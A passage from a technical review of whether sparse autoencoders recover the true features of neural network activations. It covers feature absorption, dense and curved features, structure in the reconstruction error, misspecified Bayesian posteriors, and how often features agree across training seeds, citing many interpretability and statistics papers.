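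To test whether the encoder was responsible, Nelson and colleagues kept the learned dictionaries and computed the codes with a greedy search. On synthetic data, this raised the overlap of the second SAE from 0.487 to 0.914, so its dictionaries were consistent and its encoder had caused the low overlap. On Pythia, the search lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398. Evidently, dictionaries that are similar between runs still allow several different codes there. The isometry penalty raised the search's overlap on Pythia to 0.472 but made the encoder less consistent.

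Nelson and colleagues suspect that poor optimisation explains most of the remaining disagreement on Pythia, though they add that the SAEs may be too small to represent the activations. The theorem suggests another explanation. The synthetic data have an exact sparse code, so the dictionaries from two runs with almost no error can differ only slightly. On Pythia, even the best version leaves 15% of the activations' squared length unexplained, and different dictionaries may reach that same error. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

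Training time also matters. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), Liu studied SAEs on a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. The SAEs' reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement between runs kept improving for more than 1,000 epochs. An analyst who stops training when the loss levels off could therefore stop much too early.

Disagreement between runs sets a minimum on their error. For the full version on Pythia, matched atoms have an average cosine similarity of 0.80, or an angle of about 37 degrees. For any given true atom, at least one atom in a pair at that angle must be 18 degrees or more away from it. Similarly, if 40 features are truly active on a token and two runs share only 22 active atoms, at least one run must have nine or more wrong.

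Agreement between runs does not guarantee that they found the true features. Principal component analysis normally returns the same directions on every run, even if the true features have different directions. In the earlier example with Laplace weights, every well-optimised run would learn atoms further apart than the true ones, and the runs would agree perfectly. Nelson and colleagues therefore describe agreement as a minimum requirement and do not claim to recover true features.

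### Comparing the theorems

The last column of the table distinguishes results about the best possible solution from results about a network that training has produced.

| Result | Main assumptions | What it establishes | Measurable on a real model? | Optimum or trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Sheen and colleagues, identifiability | Few features per token, rare co-occurrence, nearly perpendicular atoms | True directions, allowing for splitting | No, they concern the true features | Neither: any exact decomposition that meets the conditions |
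| Chen, Sheen and colleagues, training | Random atoms, suitable firing rate, extremely wide SAE | At least one unit close to each true atom | Only width and firing rate | Trained network, with a simplified algorithm |
| Cui and colleagues | One active feature at a time, no positive inner products | True atoms and codes, with exceptions | No | Optimum |
| Tang and colleagues | Less than one active feature per token on average | Zero loss without recovery, and points where training can stall | No | Optimum and stationary points |
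| *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* | Features with fixed directions and positive weights | Merging and splitting can be favourable | No | Population objective |
| Nelson and colleagues | Low error on every token, isometry on observed supports, varied supports and codes | Agreement between two runs, not truth | Largely, because they concern the SAE itself | Any two trained networks that meet the conditions |

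## Where activations depart from the assumptions

The recovery theorems make assumptions about how features occur together, what the noise looks like and how many features there are. Measurements on real models contradict most of these assumptions to some degree. The effect of a failed assumption depends on which step of the proof uses it. The failure can leave too little prior probability near the truth, make the likelihood wrong, undermine identifiability or reduce the information in a given number of tokens.

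### Parent and child features

Features often form hierarchies, as with French and French verbs. Suppose the atoms f (French) and v (verb) are perpendicular unit vectors, and each has weight 1 when present. The table compares the codes under the true dictionary with those under a dictionary that replaces v with a unit atom along f + v.

| Token | Share of tokens | Activation | True code | Alternative code |
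|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not French | 75% | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| French, not a verb | 20% | f | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| French verb | 5% | f + v | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every token exactly. The average L1 norm is 0.30 for the true dictionary and 0.27 for the alternative, and the average number of active atoms falls from 0.30 to 0.25, so a penalty on either favours the wrong dictionary. A ReLU encoder can compute the alternative code, because projecting onto f − v gives 1 for the activation f and 0 for f + v. The French atom is then inactive on one French token in five. This is feature absorption, which Tang and colleagues' theory allows for.

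*A is for Absorption* (2024) reproduced the effect with four planted features in 50 dimensions. An SAE with four atoms recovered all four features when they fired independently. When one feature (the child) fired only alongside another (the parent), the parent's atom stopped firing on tokens where both features were present, and the child's atom included the parent's direction.

Identifiability fails here, and varying the weights restores only part of it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use the identity

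z_f f + z_v v = (z_f + λz_v) f + z_v (v − λf).

Absorption corresponds to λ = −1. It requires the French weight to be at least as large as the verb weight on every token, since otherwise one of the new weights would be negative. If all combinations of positive weights occur, λ cannot be negative, but it can still be positive. The verb atom can therefore lean away from the French atom by any amount while both atoms fire on the same tokens as before. So Peng and colleagues' theorem for hierarchies guarantees that we can recover when the features fire, but not their directions.

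Hierarchies are common among learned features. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Their largest SAE for Google's gemini-embedding-2 had 131,072 atoms. They found 114,762 parent–child pairs in it, some of which form a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns.

### Measured absorption

Measuring absorption requires a concept with known right answers. *A is for Absorption* used the first letters of words, and compared SAE atoms in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with linear probes (classifiers trained on labelled examples). The "starts with S" atom that misses the word "short" is in layer 3. The atom that fires instead contains only about a fifth as much of the S direction but fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Deleting this atom sharply reduced the model's preference for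 the correct letter, but deleting it had no significant effect after the S direction was removed from it.

Average absorption rates in *A is for Absorption* reached about 35% and rose as dictionaries became wider or sparser, according to Shi and colleagues. The measure depends on three thresholds chosen by hand. The paper says it probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several atoms share the absorbed feature or where the parent fires weakly. All these rates concern spelling, and nobody knows how far they apply to a concept such as deception.

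*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, measures absorption with a metric that detects partial cases. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, absorption worsened for almost every SAE design as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 atoms. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports SAE absorption scores of 36.3 and 33.1 for layers 10 and 14 of the same model, but with a spread of about ±20.

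A dictionary that is too narrow produces a different error, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls hedging. Suppose the dictionary has an atom for French but none for French verbs. If the French atom fires with weight 1 on all French tokens, the atom that best reconstructs them is their average activation, f + 0.2v. This atom is tilted 11 degrees towards the verb atom, even without a sparsity penalty.

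### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption by requiring the first few atoms to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. Suppose the first group contains only the French atom. If that atom is inactive on a French verb, the group's squared error on that token is 2 instead of 1. This adds 0.05 to the average loss, while absorption lowers the average L1 norm by only 0.03, so absorption no longer lowers the total loss unless the sparsity penalty is large. However, the first group is itself a narrow dictionary, so hedging can still tilt its atoms.

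In SAEBench, the Matryoshka design had the least absorption and worsened only slightly as width increased. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models use its nested loss. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee that the same features recur across training runs. *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that Matryoshka SAEs also do not indicate which atom is the parent of which.

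*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) makes the hierarchy explicit by giving each atom in a top-level SAE its own small SAE, which runs only when that atom is active. A child feature therefore cannot be active unless its parent is. On a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, this design reconstructed better than a standard SAE. Shi and colleagues caution that a nested design imposes a hierarchy in advance and does not show that the language model uses it.

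Peng and colleagues instead suggest wider dictionaries with more active atoms. For words starting with "a", recovery of the parent feature fell as the dictionary grew, then rose at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active atoms as the largest ones. Across three hierarchies, average recovery at every level was highest with 65,000 or 131,000 atoms. This seems to conflict with SAEBench, where width made absorption worse, but the two results are not directly comparable because Peng and colleagues raised the number of active atoms from 32 to 128 as the dictionary grew and studied embeddings of whole texts.

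### Features that fire on a large share of tokens

Some SAE atoms fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, which is hard to reconcile with sparse codes. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training creates these dense atoms or they reflect something in the activations. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, deleted the subspace spanned by its dense atoms from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense atoms. Deleting the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense atoms did not have this effect. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense atoms.

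Many dense atoms also have recognisable roles. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which is relevant at every token. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 output tokens it affects most start with R. Deleting another pair changed how spread out the model's predictions were.

Most atoms that fire on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Each pair seems to represent one signal that can be positive or negative, so counting atoms overstates the number of signals. Allowing negative weights, as Nelson and colleagues did, would remove this particular mismatch.

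The problem for Li and colleagues' theorem, with tokens as objects, is prior mass. For a feature on a fixed share of T tokens, the prior probability of its exact column shrinks exponentially in T. The exponent is about 0.06T for a feature on 1% of tokens and 0.61T for one on 30%, so a dense feature costs about eleven times as much. A model with a separate dense component,

x = Dz + Bu + ε,

would avoid this cost by letting the factors u be active on every token. But if several of these factors are close to normally distributed, any rotation of them fits equally well. Sun and colleagues' deletion experiment has the same limit. It shows that the dense subspace is real, but not that the SAE's atoms are the right axes within it.

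### Circles and curves

The equation x = Dz gives each feature one direction, and the feature's weight can change only how far the activation moves along that direction. Days of the week and colours each seem to need more than a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. In these activations, weekdays lie around a loop and colours on a curved surface, with similar values close together. Moving an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday changed the model's output probabilities smoothly.

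Suppose x = a cos θ + b sin θ, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors and all angles θ are equally likely. Then x lies on a circle, which has no preferred axes. The average fourth power of the coordinate is 3/8 along every direction in the plane, whereas for the two lines considered earlier it was largest along the atoms. The data therefore determine the plane but not any particular atoms within it.

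An SAE can still cover the circle with local atoms. If one atom is active at a time, seven evenly spaced atoms leave an average of 6.4% of the squared length unexplained, 14 leave 1.7% and 28 leave 0.4%. Rotating the whole set leaves these errors unchanged, so widening the dictionary can keep splitting the circle into shorter arcs without ever reaching a true set of atoms.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on 500 million tokens and analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. They looked for small groups of atoms that span the space containing a curve. The variance explained levelled off only when the groups had many more atoms than the space has dimensions. When the curve represented calendar years, most SAEs learned some atoms that fire on years ending in a particular digit and others that carry information about the decade.

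A richer model could use curves or subspaces as its components. Bhalla and colleagues propose one in which an activation is the sum of points on a few curved surfaces, and an ordinary feature is the special case where the surface is a straight ray. A theorem for such a model could aim to recover each surface or the subspace that contains it. For now, Bhalla and colleagues group the atoms of existing SAEs by how they fire together. This recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as an unfamiliar one related to measurement uncertainty in science.

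The evidence for curved features is inconclusive. Shi and colleagues describe a competing explanation, in which a circle of months results from compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. They also note that GPT-2 Small has clean circles for weekdays, yet answers only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly. A circle in the activations therefore does not show that the model computes with it.

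### Structure in the reconstruction error

The theorems treat whatever the dictionary leaves out as simple noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of this error a linear function of the activation can predict. Across public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the prediction explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector, averaged over coordinates, and 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length.

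The result for the error vector is weaker evidence than it looks. An activation contains its own noise, so a linear function of the activation can partly predict even pure noise. If noise made up 20% of the variance in every direction, such a function would explain 20% of the variance in the noise. In directions with little signal, it would explain nearly all of the noise variance.

The result for the squared length is harder to reconcile with simple noise. If the noise is independent of the features and symmetric around zero, no linear function of the activation can predict the noise's squared length. The errors are systematically larger on some tokens than on others, and tokens that are hard for a small SAE tend to stay hard for a larger one. A likelihood with the same noise variance for every token is therefore wrong.

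Part of the error comes from features that the dictionary has not yet learned, and a wider dictionary can reduce it. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active atoms, Shi and colleagues report the fitted curve for the share of variance left unexplained by a dictionary of K atoms as

0.186 + 2.708 K^(−0.317).

This gives 31% for 16,384 atoms and 22% for a million, and it levels off near 19%. The 19% limit is extrapolated at a fixed level of sparsity, so it does not prove that this part of the activation cannot be explained. Engels and colleagues also tried a more careful search for the codes, but it only slightly reduced the part of the error that a linear function could not predict. The one-pass encoder does not seem to be the main cause of that part of the error.

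A model could let the noise variance depend on the token and include a dense component. But its designer would still have to decide which parts of the error are noise and which are missing features. Fitting the error well would not settle this, because a flexible noise model can also absorb rare features needed for monitoring.

### Dependence between successive tokens

Most of these theorems use a likelihood that treats tokens as independent draws. In a text, however, a topic or language persists for many tokens. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each activation depends on earlier ones by projecting it onto the space they span. In two language models, 500 tokens of context explained up to 80% of an activation's variance, whereas 500 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would explain about 12%.

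Dependence between tokens reduces the effective sample size. Suppose the presence of a feature has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, and this correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further token. Then 512 million tokens give only as precise an estimate of how often the feature occurs as 27 million independent ones would. That effective sample size still exceeds K², which is about 17 million for the Pythia SAE. As long as distant passages are nearly independent, more text still adds information, so dependence of this kind need not prevent consistency.

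Modeling the dependence between tokens could improve identifiability. Suppose two normally distributed factors have perpendicular atoms and equal variance. The covariance of individual activations does not identify the atoms. But if one factor has a correlation of 0.9 between successive tokens and the other 0.2, the covariance between each activation and the next is largest along the first atom and smallest along the second, which identifies both.

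Lubana and colleagues also found that activations vary in more dimensions later in a text, but the standard SAE prior gives the number of active features the same distribution at every position. If the activations around a point vary in at least as many directions as the SAE has active atoms, an accurate SAE has to switch atoms even between nearby activations. An SAE with a fixed number k of active atoms can therefore split a smoothly varying state among different sets of atoms, and collecting more tokens does not prevent this.

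Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to standard SAEs, first predicts part of each activation from its context, then applies a sparse code to the remainder. Only the remainder has to be uncorrelated over time. In experiments, the predictable part tracked events in stories and correctly handled sentences whose beginnings invite a wrong reading, while standard SAEs did poorly on these tasks.

### Fragmented concepts in images

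Vision models divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each. As Mencattini and colleagues point out, shuffling the patches does not change the standard SAE loss, so the loss cannot favour a feature that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces of it. SAEs often split a single concept between several atoms, and the area where an atom fires may have holes inside the object.

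Sharing an image explains only part of the dependence between patches. In DINOv2, an image model from Meta, a patch's neighbours explained more of its activation than an equal number of randomly chosen patches from the same image. The prior treats the codes as independent, so it leaves out this extra information.

Adding more images does not correct for a wrong prior on the codes, because each patch has its own code. If the dictionary's likelihood averages over the codes, the wrong prior makes that likelihood wrong too.

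Mencattini and colleagues' Spatial-SAE splits each code into a smooth part, which tends to be similar across neighbouring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. On synthetic images, it recovered the known concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, its features matched objects and regions better for all four SAE designs tested, but it reconstructed fine detail somewhat less well. The synthetic images had the kind of spatial dependence that the new prior assumes, so the improvement on them shows the benefit of a prior that matches the data.

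### A long tail of rare features

Many theorems fix the number of features K while the number of tokens grows, but text may have no limit on the number of features. If the feature of rank r occurs with frequency proportional to r^(−1.5), a hundred times as many tokens would contain about 22 times as many features that occur at least a thousand times. Under the ordinary Indian buffet process, going from one million to 100 million tokens raises the expected number of features by only a third. The prior therefore gives little probability to the growth that this long tail implies. Yee Whye Teh and Dilan Görür introduced a version of the process with power-law growth in 2009, which fixes this mismatch but does not supply more examples of the rare features.

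Peng and colleagues study dictionaries too small to hold every feature. They prove that if the features do not form hierarchies, a dictionary with close to the lowest possible loss recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the total frequency of the features that do not fit. If the r-th most common feature has frequency proportional to r^(−1.5), the guarantee covers on the order of K^(1/3) features for a dictionary of K atoms, or about 50 for 131,072 atoms, ignoring the constant. If frequency is instead proportional to 1/r and there are ten times as many features as atoms, then with a constant of 1 the guarantee would not cover even the most common feature. Their simulations recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

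SAEs tend to find common features first. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) planted features with long-tailed frequencies in artificial data. Three SAE designs recovered 7% to 9% of these features and a TopK SAE recovered 43%, almost all among the most frequent.

Widening the dictionary can reveal rare features, but it can also split common ones. In layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, *A is for Absorption* reports one atom for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". Such distinctions may be useful, but splitting does not show that the data contain finer features. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data come from only two clusters, yet a random dictionary of 1,000 atoms has a lower SAE loss than the best dictionary of two. The loss alone therefore cannot determine K.

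### Whether a true set of features exists

A single true dictionary can exist even when tokens are dependent, noise is uneven and signals take both signs, so a theorem for a richer model could still show that the dictionary is recoverable. When features form hierarchies or curves, the data may determine only firing patterns or subspaces, in which case a theorem could show recovery only of those. Other findings raise doubts about whether the activations have a true set of components with fixed meanings.

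One departure is that the atoms can be decomposed. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Leask and colleagues, who trained a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of an SAE for GPT-2. The second SAE had 2,304 atoms, with about four active at a time, and explained 55% of the variance in the original atoms. An atom for Einstein, for example, can break down into parts for "German" and "physicist". However, Leask and colleagues decomposed only the SAE's weights and did not test whether the language model uses the parts separately.

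Some dense atoms also seem to change meaning with context. Sun and colleagues found a pair in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They steered the model with such pairs and asked a language model which atom's typical examples the output resembled. For the pairs where steering worked best, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the atoms have a general meaning that is hard to describe. If they don't, x = Dz could hold exactly even though no fixed label for these atoms would be correct.

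The best evidence for a true set of features comes from Peng and colleagues' comparisons between dictionaries. For the two embedding models, 73% and 69% of the atoms in SAEs with 4,096 atoms had a match in every larger SAE, up to one with 131,072 atoms. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of atoms matched. Principal components, the directions of greatest variance, matched in at most 15% of cases and typically in about 1%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

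A match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. So many matches are very unlikely to occur by chance in thousands of dimensions, but two atoms that far apart are not both accurate estimates of the same direction. All the SAEs also used the same kind of loss, so they could share its biases.

Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem would give a stronger reason to believe in a true set. If an exact sparse dictionary exists and the codes are varied enough, any smaller exact dictionary must use at least twice as many atoms for at least one activation. But the SAEs trained so far are not exact. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) offers small reconstruction errors, measured on image captions with 8,192-atom SAEs, as support for sparsity. With 128 active atoms, the residual was 0.13 for one text-embedding model but 0.22 for Gemma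 3 4B. Sparse linear codes therefore approximate some representations well, but the uniqueness theorem does not cover approximate dictionaries.

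## What a posterior converges to when the model is wrong

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters produces the true distribution of the data. Every model of activations considered so far is probably misspecified. The posterior narrows anyway, because Bayes' rule compares the model's parameter settings only with each other. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, worked out what the posterior converges to in this case.

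### The nearest distribution

Their answer uses the KL divergence, the measure of closeness from variational inference. From the true distribution P₀ to a candidate P, it is

K(P₀, P) = E₀[log(p₀(x)/p(x))],

where p₀ and p are the densities and E₀ is the average over data from P₀. Let P* be the candidate with the smallest divergence. After n independent observations, the log-likelihood of P* exceeds that of P by about n times the difference between their divergences. If P is only 0.01 further from the truth than P*, its likelihood after 10,000 observations is typically around e^100 times smaller.

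Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that the posterior concentrates on P* under two main conditions. The prior must give enough probability to distributions near P*, and the model must not be too complex. The theorem is about distributions, so if several dictionaries produce P*, it doesn't establish which of them has the most posterior probability.

### Narrow posteriors around wrong answers

For smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior usually narrows around P* at the rate 1/√n, the same rate as around the truth when the model is correct. Its width therefore doesn't indicate whether the model is correct.

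In a more extreme example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, but the model allows only means of 1 or more. The posterior narrows around 1 at the rate 1/n. With 10,000 observations, about 95% of it lies within 0.0003 of 1, whereas a correct model would give a posterior standard deviation of 0.01.

If the true mean is 0 but the model allows only means of at most −1 or at least 1, then −1 and 1 are equally close to the truth. Yet with 10,000 observations, the posterior puts more than 99% of its probability on one side in about 98% of data sets, and that side matches the sign of the sample mean. Two analysts with separate data could therefore reach opposite conclusions, each with near certainty.

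A wrong model can still give the right answer to a question, as long as P* has the right value of the quantity of interest. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression model with normal errors can recover the true regression function even if the errors are not normal, provided that they average zero and large errors are rare enough.

### Sparse codes fitted with a Gaussian model

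Suppose activations come from sparse codes, but an analyst fits the Gaussian latent feature model, in which each activation is normal with mean zero and covariance Σ. If the true distribution has mean zero and covariance S, its divergence from the model is

constant + ½[log det Σ + tr(Σ⁻¹S)],

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and the constant does not depend on Σ. The nearest point therefore depends on the data only through S. If the model allows Σ = S, that is the minimum.

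In the earlier example of two lines in a plane, with a little noise added so that the data have a density, every rotation of the two atoms fits the covariance equally well. If the prior treats all directions alike, the posterior for the atoms' orientation therefore stays uniform however many tokens there are. The fourth moment would identify the atoms, but a Gaussian likelihood doesn't use it.

The posterior for the covariance centres on the right value, but it is too narrow. Along an atom, the sample variance fluctuates roughly 1.6 times as much between data sets as the Gaussian posterior implies.

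### A circle fitted with separate atoms

The previous section described evidence that some features vary around a circle. Suppose each activation is a uniformly random point on a circle of radius 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. The fitted model has seven evenly spaced atoms of length 1, exactly one of which is active on each token, with weight 1. Only the orientation of the set is unknown.

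All orientations are equally near the truth, but the posterior still concentrates on one because the angles in any sample are slightly uneven by chance. Some orientation fits this unevenness best, and its lead in log-likelihood grows roughly like √T. With 10,000 tokens, the posterior typically settles on one orientation to within a degree, although neighbouring atoms are 51 degrees apart. A new sample would lead to an unrelated orientation with similar confidence. The atoms therefore look well determined, whereas in the Gaussian case the posterior stays uniform and so shows that the directions are unknown.

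### When the number of components never settles

Letting the data choose the number of atoms fails in mixture models if the assumed shape of the clusters, or components, is even slightly wrong. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that the posterior probability of any particular finite number of components then tends to zero as the amount of data grows.

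The proof has two steps. First, if finite mixtures can approximate the true distribution arbitrarily well and the prior gives such mixtures enough probability, Schwartz's theorem implies that the posterior concentrates on the true distribution. Second, for any fixed k, the mixtures with at most k components all stay some minimum distance away from the true distribution. Otherwise a sequence of them would converge to it, and under mild conditions the limit would be a mixture of at most k components, which the true distribution is not. The posterior probability of at most k components therefore goes to zero for every fixed k. If the prior caps the number of components, the posterior typically concentrates on that maximum.

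Cai and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures to data from two Gaussian components, with 1% of the observations replaced by draws from a Laplace distribution. Even this small contamination made the inferred number of components keep growing with the sample size. On gene expression data from mouse brain cells, the posterior matched the accepted number of cell types with 100 cells but shifted to larger numbers as they increased the sample to about 3,000 cells. The posterior looked concentrated at each sample size, so an analyst with a single data set would have had no warning of the problem.

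The circle model is a mixture because only one atom is active at a time, so the theorem applies when the number of atoms isn't fixed. The number of atoms grows slowly because the noise blurs neighbouring atoms together. A rough calculation, with a penalty of log T for each atom's angle and frequency, gives about 20 atoms for 1,000 tokens, 33 for a million and just over 40 for 512 million.

### What carries over to feature models

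When several features can be active together, the model is no longer a mixture of this kind, and Cai and colleagues' theorem does not cover it. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) gives a more general argument that applies to many models. If a larger model is closer to the truth, its advantage in log-likelihood grows in proportion to n, while the usual penalty for extra parameters grows only like log n. For one more atom with 768 coordinates and 512 million tokens, the penalty is about 7,700. An average log-likelihood gain of about 0.000015 per token is enough to outweigh it, whether the gain comes from a real feature or from the wrong noise distribution.

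Whether the number of features grows forever depends on the model. It cannot grow forever in Li and colleagues' binary model with a fixed set of objects, because every feature raises the variance of at least one object, and too many features would fit the data badly. But the number can still settle on a wrong value. Suppose an object has one feature that no other object shares, with strength 1.3 instead of 1. Its variance is 1.3² + 1 = 2.69, but the model allows only whole numbers, 2 for one feature and 3 for two. The divergence is 0.021 per sample smaller for 3 than for 2. After 10,000 samples, the likelihood is typically around e^214 times higher for two features than for one.

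A factor model cannot have more useful factors than coordinates, but a wrong noise assumption can push it close to that limit even when the data contain no features. Suppose there are 768 coordinates and no features, and the noise variance differs slightly between coordinates. A model that assumes equal noise variances needs 767 factors to match this covariance exactly. With enough data, the posterior will concentrate on models with all 767 factors if the prior allows it.

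Simulations of mutational signatures show how large the effect can be. The data are counts of mutations in tumours, and each tumour's expected counts are a weighted sum of a few signatures, much like atoms. Real counts often vary more than the usual Poisson model allows. *Model selection and robust inference of mutational signatures* (2022) found that other methods greatly overestimated the number of signatures in such data. In *Compressive Bayesian non-negative matrix factorization for mutational signatures analysis* (2024), the paper's proposed method overestimated the number only slightly, and an existing, more conservative method did well despite the wrong noise model. So extra components can absorb misfit in additive models, but the size of the error depends on the method.

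### Why good prediction is not enough

One reply is that a misspecified posterior still predicts well. The KL divergence is the extra log loss from predicting with P instead of P₀, so P* is the best predictor in the model under log loss. Gao and colleagues' oracle inequality gives a similar guarantee for the squared error of sparse dictionaries.

Neither result covers the features, since rotating the atoms on the circle leaves the predictions equally good. Guha, Ho and Nguyen (2019) study this gap between predictions and parameters in *On posterior contraction of parameters and interpretability in Bayesian mixture modeling*, for mixtures whose components have the wrong shape. The posterior for the components' locations and weights contracts to the values that give the distribution nearest to the true one, and these generally differ from the true values. That nearest distribution may have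 infinitely many components even if the data came from only a few.

Convergence to those values can also be very slow. For Gaussian components that differ only in location, Guha and colleagues derive a rate of 1/√(log n) for the components, while Kleijn and van der Vaart's rate for the overall distribution is log n/√n. Going from a million to a trillion observations shrinks the bound for the distribution by a factor of 500 and the bound for the components by a factor of 1.4. The rate is faster with Laplace components, but the posterior still converges to the wrong components, and Guha and colleagues leave open how these relate to the true ones.

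### Fractional and coarsened posteriors

Another reply is to use a fractional posterior, which is less concentrated because it raises the likelihood to a fixed power between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2016), in *Bayesian fractional posteriors*, show that it contracts to the same nearest point under simpler conditions, mainly that the prior puts enough probability near that point. This is an advantage, since they cite simulations in which the ordinary posterior failed to reach the nearest point. But if the nearest point has the wrong features, the fractional posterior will contract to those features too.

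Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior does not keep narrowing. Instead of assuming that the model produced the observed data exactly, it assumes only that the model produced data close to them. In its simplest form, this amounts to raising the likelihood to the power

1/(1 + n/a),

where the analyst chooses a. The effective sample size is n/(1 + n/a), which never exceeds a.

In Miller and Dunson's example, the recorded tosses of a fair coin are slightly corrupted, so that 51% are heads. Suppose the analyst gives equal prior probability to a fair coin and to an unknown bias. With 100,000 tosses and exactly 51% heads, the ordinary posterior gives the fair coin a probability of less than one in a million. Setting a to 1,250, which allows for errors of about two percentage points, raises that probability to about 96%.

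They also fitted Gaussian mixtures to data from two skewed groups. The ordinary posterior used more and more components as the sample grew, while the coarsened posterior, with a = 100, continued to favour two. The coarsened posterior fitted the data less closely but described the two groups better.

For activations, the difficulty is choosing a. Miller and Dunson suggest making 1/a roughly equal to the expected divergence between model and data, but they have no method for learning it from the data. Divergence adds up over independent components. If 768 perpendicular atoms have independent Laplace weights and the model assumes normal ones, the divergence is about 56 per token, so a would be about 0.02 and the effective sample a small fraction of one token. A larger a would cause a problem for monitoring. At an effective sample size of 1,000, a feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would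 count as a tenth of an occurrence, so the posterior would have almost no evidence for it.

Coarsening would stop the number of atoms on the circle from growing, but the final number would depend on a. It would not help with the Gaussian model, because that model's likelihood contains no information about directions, and weakening it cannot add any.

### Can checks of fit expose the failure?

In the Gaussian case, a simple check shows that the model is wrong. With 1,000 tokens, the fourth moment along the atoms is already clearly higher than the model predicts. The check doesn't show what to replace the model with, because the fourth moment could be high in every direction without any atoms if the overall length of the activations varied between tokens.

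Seven atoms on a circle would also fail a check, because some tokens lie halfway between two atoms, more than four noise standard deviations from either. But a posterior that can add atoms will do so until the remaining misfit is too small to justify another. The model may then pass most checks even though its atoms are arbitrary. Fitting it to a second sample would be a better test of this, because the atoms would probably land in different places.

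With 512 million tokens, a strict test would reject almost any model. Miller and Dunson point to tests of whether the data lie within a tolerated distance of the model, which are more useful at this scale. Passing such a test shows that the model approximates the distribution well, so it supports the same claims as good prediction does. No check of fit can decide between three and four features for the three objects whose similarity matrix fits both.

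## Tests of recovery on trained autoencoders

No theorem covers every step from activations to the labelled features of a trained SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same atoms under four conditions. Both runs must minimise the same objective, the average loss on the sample must converge to that objective, training must find the minimum, and all minima must have the same atoms. The last two conditions are the most doubtful, and even if they hold, the theorem shows only that the runs agree. Researchers therefore test trained SAEs directly.

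### Agreement between seeds

One test is to retrain an SAE from different random starting weights and check whether the same features come back. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with SAEs of about 33,000 atoms on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features of two runs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the atoms. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each time with a similarity of at least 0.7.

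Two SAE training runs shared only 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even among nine Pythia runs, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run. Longer training raised the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active atoms lowered it. By contrast, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match between runs of an SAE with 15 atoms. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

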